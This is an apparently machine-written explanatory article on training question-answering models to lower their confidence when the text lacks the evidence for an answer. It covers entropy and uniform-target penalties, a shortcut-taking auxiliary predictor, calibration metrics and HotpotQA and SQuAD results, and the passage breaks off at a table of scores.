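# Training question-answering models to lower confidence on unanswerable inputs

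## Questions, evidence and confidence

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that develops programs to answer questions in ordinary language. In reading comprehension, a widely studied form, the program receives a question and a text and must find the answer in the text. The programs discussed here are neural networks trained on large collections of questions and answers, and they give a measure of confidence with each answer. That confidence is often high even when the text does not support the answer. One proposed remedy is to train the network to report low confidence whenever the evidence is missing. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the network's reading comprehension or only lowers its confidence.

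Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) give an example of the problem in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*. The question is "which country got independence when World War II ended?" and the passage is "Korea got independence in 1945". Models correctly answer "Korea", but the passage doesn't say when the war ended, so it doesn't link Korea's independence to that event. Because the question asks for a country and the passage mentions only one, a model can answer correctly without that link. A cue like this, which often gives the right answer without the reasoning the question requires, is called a shortcut. If the passage were changed to "Ghana got independence in 1957", a model relying on the same cue would presumably answer "Ghana" just as confidently.

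A question counts as answerable here only if the text by itself justifies the answer. If the text doesn't establish when the war ended, a question about the date is unanswerable, even though most people know it and any large language model can produce it. Anyone who wants to check an answer against a contract or a medical record needs this standard.

### Evidence present, evidence missing

The Korea passage becomes evidence-positive if the sentence "World War II ended in 1945" is added, because it then contains the answer and every fact needed to justify it. The original passage is evidence-negative because it contains the correct answer string but lacks a necessary fact. A passage about the opening of the war in 1939 that doesn't mention Korea contains neither the answer nor the evidence. Either of the last two passages makes the input unanswerable, which means that no answer to the question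 can be justified. A question without a text can also be unanswerable in this sense. Evidence-negative inputs are awkward to grade because a grader who only compares strings will mark "Korea" correct with or without the missing date.

A text can also lack the right answer but contain a tempting wrong one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes a paragraph that mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and a few words later names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked for the name of the treaty, a model that looks for the name of a law will pick the Act.

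Some questions have no direct answer in any text because they rest on a false premise. One example from *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", since power plants do not store current. *CREPE* reports false presuppositions in 25% of the questions collected from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and argues that such questions still deserve a response that corrects the premise. More evidence would not make the power plant question answerable as asked, unlike the Korea question, which needs only one more sentence.

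Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, add a case closer to the Korea example, in which an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and knows the dose per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They separate this from questions with no agreed answer, where more detail would not help. They want the model to abstain in all these cases, and they count caveats and partial answers as abstention. Most of the training methods use a narrower sense, in which the model gives "no answer" or "I don't know" in place of an answer.

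*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes unanswerable questions, whose answers no person or system could infer from the passage, from answerable questions that a particular model will get wrong. A cautious model should decline both, though for different reasons.

Newer models still have this problem. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports a margin between committing to an answer and abstaining, computed from each model's state at the end of the input. The share of unanswerable inputs that fell on the answering side averaged 27% and ranged from 11% to 41% across models.

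### Where a confidence number comes from

Many of the experiments use a span reader, a model that answers by marking a stretch of the passage. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model of that name, describes the usual construction. The network turns each word *i* of the input into a vector $T_i$. Training adds two further vectors, *S* for "the answer starts here" and *E* for "the answer ends here". The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

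$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}},$$

and the end probability has the same form with *E* in place of *S*. This operation, the softmax, turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A span from *i* to *j* gets the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the reader outputs the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

Span probabilities must sum to one, so each reflects how a candidate compares with the others in the same passage. "Korea" can get a probability of 0.95 because it is the only country mentioned. To let the model decline to answer, *BERT* adds a "no answer" span at a special marker at the front of the input. The model then gives a real answer only if the best span's score exceeds the "no answer" score by a margin τ, which the developers tune on held-out data.

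*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows that a model's span probabilities can change very little when a question loses a word needed to answer it. In one example, the passage states where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The model's start and end probabilities for the correct answer were 0.90 and 0.89. When the word "Broncos" was deleted, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.88, even though nobody could tell which team the question was about.

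A generative model, such as a chatbot, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the token probability of the whole answer, so an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. This measure makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.85 here. They can also ask the model for a number, as in "I am 80% sure", and treat that as its stated confidence.

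Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities may be trustworthy when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. An answer's token probability also depends on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four datasets and measured the probability of each answer, changing only the text before it. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A report that confidence fell is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured and how they measured it.

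Entropy describes the whole distribution over answers, where the measures above look only at the chosen one. For probabilities $p(y)$ it is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

High entropy means a model is unsure of its answer. With four possible answers and natural logarithms, entropy is highest when each answer has probability 0.25, at log 4, or about 1.39. It falls to 0.69 when two answers have probability 0.5 and the others zero, and to about 0.17 when one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The disputed confidence penalty is a training term that raises entropy on chosen inputs. For a span reader, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add the entropy of the start position to that of the end position. This treats the two positions as independent, which they aren't quite, but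 avoids listing every possible span.

### Scoring answers and scoring confidence

The usual score for a short answer is F1, which *SQuAD* (2016) defines as word overlap between the model's answer and a reference, ignoring punctuation and articles. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", precision is 1 because both of the model's words are in the reference. Recall is 0.5 because they cover two of the reference's four words, not counting "the". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67. Exact match, a stricter score, is zero. When a question has several references, the best match counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. On the Korea passage, the answer "Korea" gets an F1 of 1 with or without the date.

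Confidence needs its own metrics. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error sorts answers into confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At confidence 0.9, a wrong answer therefore scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01. A model can push its calibration error towards zero by attaching the dataset's overall accuracy to every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but this does not minimise the Brier score.

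AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of another. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose three answerable questions receive confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unanswerable ones receive 0.7 and 0.3. The answerable question ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The same confidence score can have very different AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers and for separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

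Whoever deploys the system has to pick a confidence threshold below which it abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it then answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. Kamath and colleagues found that a span reader that abstained based on its own span probability could answer 48% of a mixed set of questions while keeping risk at 20%.

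A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on unanswerable inputs. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with confidence 0.9. It correctly answers the 90 whose answers are in the text and gets the other ten, which the text doesn't answer, wrong. Its 90% accuracy matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated across the 100 questions, even though it gave 0.9 confidence to ten answers with no support in the text.

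Suppose now that those ten inputs are evidence-negative and the shortcut produces the correct string on nine of them. Suppose also that the model gets 81 of the 90 evidence-positive inputs right, rather than all of them as before. It is then right 90% of the time on each group and on the whole set, so 90% confidence is calibrated on all three. As long as "correct" means "matches the reference answer", a calibration measure cannot show that the evidence was missing.

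Kamath and colleagues observed a milder version of the averaging effect. At a span probability of 0.6, their reader was right about 80% of the time on questions like those in its training data and about 45% of the time on questions from other datasets. If the two sources contribute equally at that level, overall accuracy is about 62%, so the reader would appear well calibrated there. Their unfamiliar questions all had answers, so this example involves unfamiliar text rather than missing evidence, but the averaging works the same way.

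### HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is one of two datasets that recur throughout the debate. It contains about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia text, most of them multi-hop, meaning the answer requires combining facts from two or more passages. In its "distractor" setting, the model receives ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight retrieved as decoys. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked which sentences support each answer.

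SQuAD 2.0, by Rajpurkar and colleagues, combines the answerable questions from an earlier dataset with 53,775 unanswerable ones that crowd workers wrote about the same paragraphs. The workers had to keep each question relevant to its paragraph and make sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. A model scores 1 on an unanswerable question if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer.

### The positions

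Feng and colleagues want to lower confidence directly by training the model towards high entropy on inputs that cannot support an answer. Lee and colleagues also want low confidence on passages that lack the evidence, but they call a plain entropy penalty naive because it can lower confidence where the evidence is present too. They instead push the model's answers away from those of a second predictor trained to take the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues trained models with the entropy penalty and found that these models handled unfamiliar text no better, and sometimes worse. Trivedi and colleagues, whose 2020 work Lee and colleagues discuss, instead gave the model labels for whether a pair of paragraphs suffices to answer the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues supply unanswerable questions as training data, so that the model learns to respond "no answer". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM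 Agents* (2026) describes training the model's stated confidence by minimising the squared error between confidence and correctness.

Two disputes apply across these proposals. One is whether a model that becomes unsure when the evidence is removed was using that evidence before. The other concerns the confidence score. Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that a single threshold conflates two errors, answering an answerable question wrongly and answering an unanswerable one.

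## The case for penalising confidence when evidence is missing

The confidence penalty came out of research on explaining neural networks' answers. A common way to explain an answer is to delete each word of the input in turn, record how far the model's confidence drops, and treat the words with the largest drops as the important ones. In a procedure they call input reduction, Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word until any further deletion would have changed the model's answer. If the importance scores are accurate, the remaining words should be the ones a person needs to answer the question.

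Models usually stayed confident when their input no longer contained enough information to answer. One test used a span reader trained on SQuAD, the dataset of answerable questions that SQuAD 2.0 later extended. The researchers shortened only the question and left the paragraph whole. In one paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the reader answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a span probability of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the reader gave the same answer with a probability of 0.91.

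Reduction, which was designed to preserve the model's answers, shortened the average SQuAD question to 2.27 words. Crowd workers scored an F1 of 80.58 on a sample of full questions but only 31.72 on the reduced versions. When workers saw a reduced question next to one cut at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced one 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Feng and colleagues blame the overconfidence on the training objective. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer on questions that have one, so it never includes questions on which the model should be unsure. They also tested whether the model had trained for too long, but copies saved early in training behaved in much the same way. Standard recalibration wouldn't help, because it divides all of a model's scores by one number tuned on held-out data and so cannot lower confidence on the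 nonsensical questions alone. The problem also isn't limited to one network. Sentence pairs reduced for one model drew the same prediction from a model with a different architecture 81.3% of the time.

Their remedy was to continue training the finished model on a new objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

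The first sum is the usual training goal, taken over ordinary questions *x* with correct answers *y*. The second runs over the reduced questions $\tilde{x}$ and adds the entropy *H* of the model's answer distribution, so training favours a flat distribution on them. The second sum has weight λ, which was 0.001 for SQuAD. Because the entropy term doesn't use correct answers, it requires only inputs that don't justify any answer, and input reduction produces those automatically.

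After this extra training, accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions rose from 77.41 to 78.03. The average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, and crowd workers' F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Accuracy barely moved on the two other tasks Feng and colleagues tried, one about inference between sentences (85.71 to 85.72) and one about images (61.61 to 61.54). As a control, they also cut the training questions at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the reduced questions, so it matters which inputs are chosen for the confidence penalty.

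With the retrained model, the Tesla question stopped shrinking at "spend Astor money on ?", with a span probability of 0.52. This looks like the intended result, since the model no longer answers a bare "did". But a person could easily answer the longer fragment from the paragraph, so 0.52 may be too low. A penalty on nonsensical inputs may also lower confidence on sensible ones, though this is only one example and it doesn't include the retrained model's probability for the full question.

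### Removing support from the text

Input reduction damages the question and leaves the text whole. The Korea example needs an intact question with a damaged text, which Lee and colleagues provide using HotpotQA. They join a question's two relevant paragraphs to make a text that supports the answer, and two of its eight decoy paragraphs to make a text with neither the answer nor evidence for it. The model learns to label the second kind "no answer". Training on these two kinds of text doesn't teach the model what to do when the answer string is present but its support is missing.

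They therefore build evidence-negative texts in three ways, none of which needs human labels:

- They keep the sentence that contains the answer and delete everything else. For the Korea question this leaves "Korea got independence in 1945".
- They put the answer sentence together with decoy paragraphs, so the text is longer but still doesn't say when the war ended.
- They pair one relevant paragraph with one decoy. The model might get the whole paragraph about Korea, with an unrelated one in place of the paragraph about the war.

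The longer texts matter because a model trained only on isolated sentences could learn to lower its confidence whenever the input is short. Much of the material in the paragraph-and-decoy texts is relevant to the question, which makes the missing fact harder to notice.

All three recipes assume that the removed text was necessary, but sometimes it won't be. If the answer sentence read "Korea got independence in 1945, at the end of World War II", it would support the answer on its own, and the model would be penalised for a justified response. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes this problem in training data for fact-checking models, where human annotators often mark only some of the sentences that support a claim. It uses three language models to look for further evidence, and adds any sentence that most of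 them pick to the evidence set before removing that set. Lee and colleagues have no such check on their evidence-negative texts.

They set two objectives. The model should not be overconfident on evidence-negative texts, and it should be confident on evidence-positive ones. For the second objective they need passages with all the required facts, which they assemble by measuring how the model's own confidence changes as sentences come and go. For the first, the obvious tool is a penalty on distance from uniform:

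$$R = \sum_{i \in E^-} D_{KL}\big(P_i \,\|\, U\big).$$

Here $E^-$ is the set of evidence-negative texts, $P_i$ is the model's answer distribution on text $i$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every position the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

### The same penalty in two forms

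This looks different from an entropy term, but a few lines of algebra show that it isn't. With *n* positions, the uniform probability of each is $1/n$, so

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{1/n} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j + \log n = \log n - H(P).$$

The length of the text fixes log *n*, and training cannot change it. Reducing the divergence is therefore the same as increasing the entropy. Feng and colleagues add entropy to a quantity they maximise, and Lee and colleagues add divergence to a quantity they minimise, but both push the model's answers towards a uniform distribution. They apply the penalty to different inputs and give it different weights.

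If a model gives the four positions in a text probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is log 4, about 1.39, minus this entropy, which gives about 0.80. If training flattens the distribution to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy rises to about 1.33 and the penalty falls to about 0.05.

The penalty has fallen by more than nine-tenths, yet the first position is still twice as probable as any other. If that position is "Korea", the model still answers "Korea", and its F1 score is unchanged. The lower confidence helps only when somebody reads it or sets a threshold on it. This suits a developer who wants a warning signal without changing the answers, but it also means the model can fully satisfy the penalty and still pick the only country in the passage.

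A uniform target also demands more uncertainty than ignorance justifies. A careful person who doesn't know the answer still knows that the question asks for a country, and would prefer "Korea" to "in" or "1945". In a passage of 200 tokens, the uniform distribution gives each one a probability of 0.5%. Training towards it penalises the model for using the question's grammar, which is good evidence about what kind of answer to look for.

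### Why supported answers may suffer

The plain penalty can also lower confidence in supported answers. An evidence-negative text and its evidence-positive counterpart share a question, an answer and often the whole sentence that contains the answer, so a change that lowers confidence on one is likely to lower it on the other.

As a toy example, suppose a model scores four positions and gives three of them 0. "Korea" gets 2.83 for being a country, plus another 1 if the text connects its independence to the end of the war. The softmax then gives "Korea" a probability of 0.85 without the connection and 0.94 with it. Suppose the penalty lowers the score for being a country to 0.69. The probability without the connection falls to 0.40, as intended, but if nothing else changes, the probability with it also falls, to 0.64. To restore the 0.94, the model has to raise the score for the connection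 from 1 to about 3.1, which it can learn to do only from texts that contain the connection.

Lee and colleagues cite two earlier papers as evidence that this happens in practice. The support is indirect, because neither paper tried an entropy penalty on texts with missing evidence and both report mainly accuracy.

The first is about shortcuts in classifying pairs of sentences. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, start from methods that train a weak model on the shortcut alone, such as the proportion of words two sentences share, and then reduce the influence of any training example the weak model gets right. This improves results on test sets where the shortcut fails but worsens them on ordinary data. On duplicate pairs of Quora questions, a standard model scored 88.4%, while two models trained this way scored 80.8% and 77.5%. Utama and colleagues attribute the drop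 to the easy examples having too little influence on the main model's training.

Their own method keeps every example but softens its target. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way and take its probabilities $\hat{p}_j$ for each label *j*. If β is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label, the new target is

$$S_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

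When β is 0, the target matches the teacher's distribution, and as β approaches 1, it approaches uniform. For example, with four labels and β of 0.8, a teacher probability of 0.85 for the favoured label becomes a target of about 0.37. On a large sentence-inference dataset, this left ordinary accuracy unchanged at 84.3% and raised accuracy on a test set with misleading word overlap from 61.1% to 69.1%.

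Lowering confidence in proportion to the strength of the shortcut can work well, which supports the general idea, but on the Quora questions it cut accuracy on duplicates from 88.4% to 85.0%. The weak model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training examples, against 12% for sentence inference, so most of the softened targets were close to uniform and left too little to learn from. This is the closest result in either cited paper to the effect that Lee and colleagues fear. A more recent method of the same kind, *DBR* (2025), does report confidence. Its debiased models are less confident overall, and *DBR* presents this as a success without separating the supported predictions from the rest.

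In one dataset of questions about images, a model that answers "tennis" whenever a question begins "What sport is" will be right on 41% of those questions without using the image. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tried to stop such guessing by adding a second classifier that saw only the question, and training the network's question encoder to make that classifier fail. Accuracy rose from 37.87% to 45.69% on a test set whose answer frequencies differed from those in training, but fell from 65.79% to 46.94% on held-out questions with the same frequencies as in training.

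When asked which animal a picture showed, the retrained model wrongly answered "beach". It had lost the cue that made guessing possible, and that cue also indicates what kind of answer the question calls for. The word "country" in the Korea question likewise both makes guessing possible and indicates the kind of answer needed.

### A second predictor that takes the shortcut

To lower confidence selectively, Lee and colleagues add a predictor whose job is to be wrong in a known way. The encoder, a relative of BERT named RoBERTa, turns the question and text into vectors. Two predictors read the same vectors. Predictor *f* gives the answers that count, with distribution *P*. Predictor *g*, with distribution $\hat{P}$, exists only during training. On each evidence-negative text *i* the loss is

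$$\hat{R}(i) = D_{CE}(\hat{P}_i, A_i) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\hat{P}_i \,\|\, P_i).$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that *g* gives to the correct answer $A_i$. Minimising it trains *g* to give "Korea" a high probability on texts that don't support that answer. Without evidence, *g* can predict the answer only by using shortcuts.

The second term measures the divergence between the two predictors, treating $\hat{P}$ as fixed. Because of the minus sign, training increases this divergence and so moves *f* away from *g*'s answers. The aim is for *f* to give less weight to the features that *g* uses and keep the ones that signal real support, which a separate term rewards on evidence-positive texts. Training does not push the encoder itself to discard the shortcut, because *g* needs it. This is an important difference from the method of Grand and Belinkov,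 in which training aims to remove the cue from the encoder altogether.

But *f* can move away from *g* without becoming less confident. Suppose *g* gives "Korea" 0.85 and three other positions 0.05 each. If *f* is uniform, the divergence is about 0.80. If *f* puts 0.85 on "1945" and 0.05 on each of the others, the divergence is about 2.27. The loss therefore favours a confident wrong answer over a uniform distribution. The divergence would also grow if *f* became more confident in "Korea" than *g* is, so the method relies on *g* being more confident than *f*.

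The divergence also has no upper limit. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) rejects a closely related objective for reasoning models, which maximises divergence from a model that takes shortcuts. It argues that a model can drive the divergence towards infinity by moving probability to odd places, without reasoning any better. That objective measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the shortcut model, but both versions can grow without bound. Lee and colleagues keep the term small. They tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for λ on held-out training data, and 0.01 worked best. They tried nothing lower, so an even smaller value might have worked as well.

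The complete loss has three parts:

$$L = \sum_{i \in A^+ \cup A^-} L_A(i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in E^-} \hat{R}(i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in E^+} u(t-K)\, L_A(i).$$

The first term covers ordinary training on the answerable pairs ($A^+$) and the pairs of decoys ($A^-$). $L_A$ is the sum of the cross-entropy for the start and end of the answer and the cross-entropy for a four-way choice between a span, "yes", "no" and no answer. The middle term is the loss with the biased predictor. The last term applies ordinary training to the evidence-positive texts ($E^+$). The switch *u* keeps this term at zero for the first *K* = 3 passes through the data, because an untrained model is bad at identifying which sentences matter.

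The four-way choice never includes the evidence-negative texts. The model learns to output "no answer" from pairs of decoys, which contain no answer. On the Korea passage, the loss changes span probabilities but does not directly train the model to abstain.

### What happened on HotpotQA

Lee and colleagues tested their models on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, first supplying only single paragraphs. HotpotQA's questions are meant to require two, so a high score on this test suggests that a model is using shortcuts. The baseline, an existing model trained on single paragraphs, scored an F1 of 68.65. The new model scored 32.61, and the researchers count the lower score as a success.

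Some of that 36-point gap probably arose because the baseline was tested on the kind of input it had trained on, while the new model had trained largely on pairs of paragraphs. Training had also pushed the new model away from the reference answer on very similar texts, so the result mainly confirms that the training had an effect. F1 can't show whether the new model was unsure on the single paragraphs or confidently chose a different answer, and the loss allows either.

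The test with pairs of paragraphs is more demanding because the new model has to do better when the support is available. It scored 68.08 and the baseline scored 62.01, though this time the format was unfamiliar to the baseline. The full system scored 70.21. It adds a component that picks five sentences from the candidate paragraphs and passes only those to the model.

The researchers also built a challenge set to exclude questions that a shortcut can solve. They ran the single-paragraph baseline on every question and discarded those on which it scored above zero, which left 1,653. The baseline's F1 on this set is 0 by construction, as it would be for any model used to filter questions this way. Another model that relied just as heavily on shortcuts would score above zero if it guessed differently on a few questions.

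On this set, the baseline scored 30.07 with pairs of paragraphs as input, the new model scored 41.69, and the full system reached 44.57. Adding the method to a stronger existing system that retrieves its own evidence raised F1 from 73.30 to 73.95 on the original set and from 48.54 to 50.15 on the challenge set.

### Which ingredient helped

These totals combine the effect of the penalty with the effects of the rest of the system. To separate them, Lee and colleagues removed parts of the full system, keeping the five selected sentences as input.

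| Training | F1, original set | F1, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence-negative or evidence-positive texts | 66.42 | 40.75 |
| Evidence-negative texts with the biased predictor | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| Evidence-negative and evidence-positive texts with the biased predictor | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Evidence-negative and evidence-positive texts with the plain penalty | 69.64 | 42.54 |

Adding the evidence-negative texts and the biased predictor to discourage shortcut answers raised F1 by 2.09 points on the original set but by only 0.03 on the challenge set, where shortcuts are supposed to fail. F1 on the challenge set rose by 3.79 points only when training also included the evidence-positive texts.

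This fits the toy calculation, in which a model has to see the connecting fact before it can learn to give it more weight. But it may also reflect practice with the test format, whatever the model learns about evidence. The evidence-positive texts are short collections of selected sentences, 3.64 on average, and the test inputs are also short collections of selected sentences. There was no run with the evidence-positive texts and without any penalty, so the results don't show whether the penalty contributes to the score of 44.57 or whether training on the positive texts alone would have reached it.

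When both sets of texts were used, the biased predictor beat the plain penalty by 0.57 F1 points on the original set and 2.03 on the challenge set. These gains are the only direct F1 evidence that the more elaborate loss is worthwhile. The predicted damage from the plain penalty is less evident, because the researchers describe it as leaving confidence on supported texts comparable to the baseline's.

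They report one score for each model, without repeated runs or error bars. With 1,653 questions, the standard error of an average F1 from sampling alone can be as high as 1.2 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but retraining with a different random start adds more. Utama and colleagues trained each of their models five times, and on the test set with misleading word overlap the standard deviations ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 points. Variation of that size on HotpotQA could produce a gap of 2.03 points by chance. The 3.79 points from the evidence-positive texts are less likely to be due to chance, though a single run isn't enough to rule it out.

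### Large language models

Hardly anyone has used this penalty to train large language models to recognise missing evidence. Researchers regularly use it on these models for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular material, such as private facts about a person.

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) minimise the divergence between the model's predictions and a uniform distribution at every token of the text to be forgotten, while training normally on other text to limit the damage. They made Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people. Their score for successful forgetting rose from 0.30 to 0.93, while a score for knowledge about other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.5% on general trivia and from 75.5% to 69.5% on school mathematics. Four other methods, which also lower the probability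 of the original answers but don't specify what should replace them, all left trivia accuracy below 8%. The entropy penalty did much less damage than these methods, but it still weakened knowledge and skills the model was supposed to keep.

Later papers try to reduce the side effects by flattening less. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) evens out the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens, since those largely determine what a model writes. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) restricts the penalty to tokens that carry the knowledge in question. *BLADE* (2026) stops penalising a token once its entropy reaches a set fraction of the maximum, because further pressure disturbs parts of the network that other answers depend on. With the fraction set to 0.9, the loss on the distribution 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 would be zero. A question-answering model for HotpotQA could use the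 same cut-off, which would partly answer the objection that a uniform target is too strict.

Unlearning is easier in one respect, because the model should stay unsure about the forgotten person whatever the prompt contains. In the Korea case, the same question should get low confidence with one text and high confidence with another, so success in unlearning doesn't show that a model can adjust its confidence to the text.

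Studies that remove evidence from large models' inputs have mostly used training signals other than a confidence penalty. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) black out the parts of an image that an answer depends on and collect the model's wrong answers. They then penalise those answers when the model sees the intact image, and report better reasoning on several benchmarks. This trains the model to use the evidence it has, but doesn't require it to be unsure when that evidence is missing. *DeFacto* (2025) also masks image evidence, and trains the model to abstain. The method most similar to the biased predictor is a reward outlined in *VisualFLIP* (2026) for answers whose token probabilities change when the critical region is removed. The paper describes this reward as exploratory and notes that a model could still inflate it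 with unrelated tokens.

Large language models also violate the original example's assumption that the model has no knowledge beyond the passage, which Park (2021) states in a blog post on the work of Lee and colleagues. A current model knows when World War II ended, so if it reads "Korea got independence in 1945" and answers "Korea", it may have supplied the missing date from memory and reasoned correctly. Penalising its confidence would then train it to be unsure of an answer it has good grounds to believe.

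In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) avoid this by giving up the uniform target. They show a model the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sample several answers for each subset, and record how often the answers are right. They then train the model so that its probability of answering, rather than seeking more information, matches that rate. If the model gets the Korea question right nine times in ten from the bare sentence, the target is 0.9. On multi-hop questions, this cut the Brier score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.182 to 0.092.

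A uniform penalty is at least meant to make confidence depend on support from the text, while a target based on success rates does not distinguish an answer the text supports from one the model remembers.

Some large models may also need less training towards high entropy than older span readers did. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed context step by step and sampled repeated answers after each step. The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer stayed high even as accuracy collapsed. But the entropy across the samples rose steadily and closely followed the loss of accuracy, with no penalty in training. A developer able to sample several answers could try that measure before retraining a model.

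## The case against: lower confidence without better generalisation

Feng and colleagues tested their retrained models' accuracy on the same datasets that supplied the training questions. A shortcut that works in training usually works on such a test too, so steady accuracy there is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. If the penalty makes models use the evidence in the input, they should do better on questions from other sources, where the old shortcuts are less reliable.

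Shinoda and colleagues trained question-answering models to be less confident on damaged inputs, but found no improvement in generalisation. Such models answer confidently, and often correctly, when the input is too damaged for a person to use, and they do badly on text unlike their training data. The researchers suspected that both known weaknesses arise because models rely on spurious cues instead of the features a human reader needs. If so, training a model to be unsure on damaged inputs should also help it with unfamiliar text.

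### Four kinds of damage

They damaged SQuAD inputs in four ways, each of which removes something people use when they read:

- deleting the function words, such as "the" and "which", from the question and the passage
- deleting the question
- shuffling the words within each sentence
- shuffling the order of the sentences in the passage

The answer itself stayed in one piece. After word shuffling, part of a passage about the Super Bowl reads "NFC Conference champion Football to Denver Broncos", with the name of the winning team intact. The loss to be minimised was

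$$L = L_{CE} - \sum_{\sigma} \lambda_\sigma H(Y \mid X_\sigma).$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss and $X_\sigma$ stands for inputs with damage of type σ. This is Feng and colleagues' penalty with the signs reversed and a separate weight $\lambda_\sigma$ for each type of damage. Some models were trained on one type of damage and others on all four.

The researchers had a causal argument for expecting a benefit. As with word-importance scores, a large difference between an answer's probabilities on the original and damaged inputs suggests that the answer depends on whatever the damage removed. If "Denver Broncos" gets 0.90 on the original passage and 0.85 after shuffling, word order seems to account for only 0.05. The penalty pushes the 0.85 towards zero, so the difference grows to nearly 0.90. But a model could produce the same difference by learning to recognise scrambled text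 and flattening its answer probabilities there, while still using its old shortcuts on ordinary text.

The experiments used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard versions of those two models, with three random seeds for each setting. The researchers chose each weight from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 according to F1 on held-out SQuAD questions. For comparison, crowd workers answered 200 questions for each kind of damage, with three workers to a question. These are the F1 scores before any penalty:

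| Input | People | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Function words deleted | 28.1 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| Question deleted | 0.1 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Words shuffled | 10.8 | 26.5 | 29.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 53.2 | 83.9 | 87.3 |

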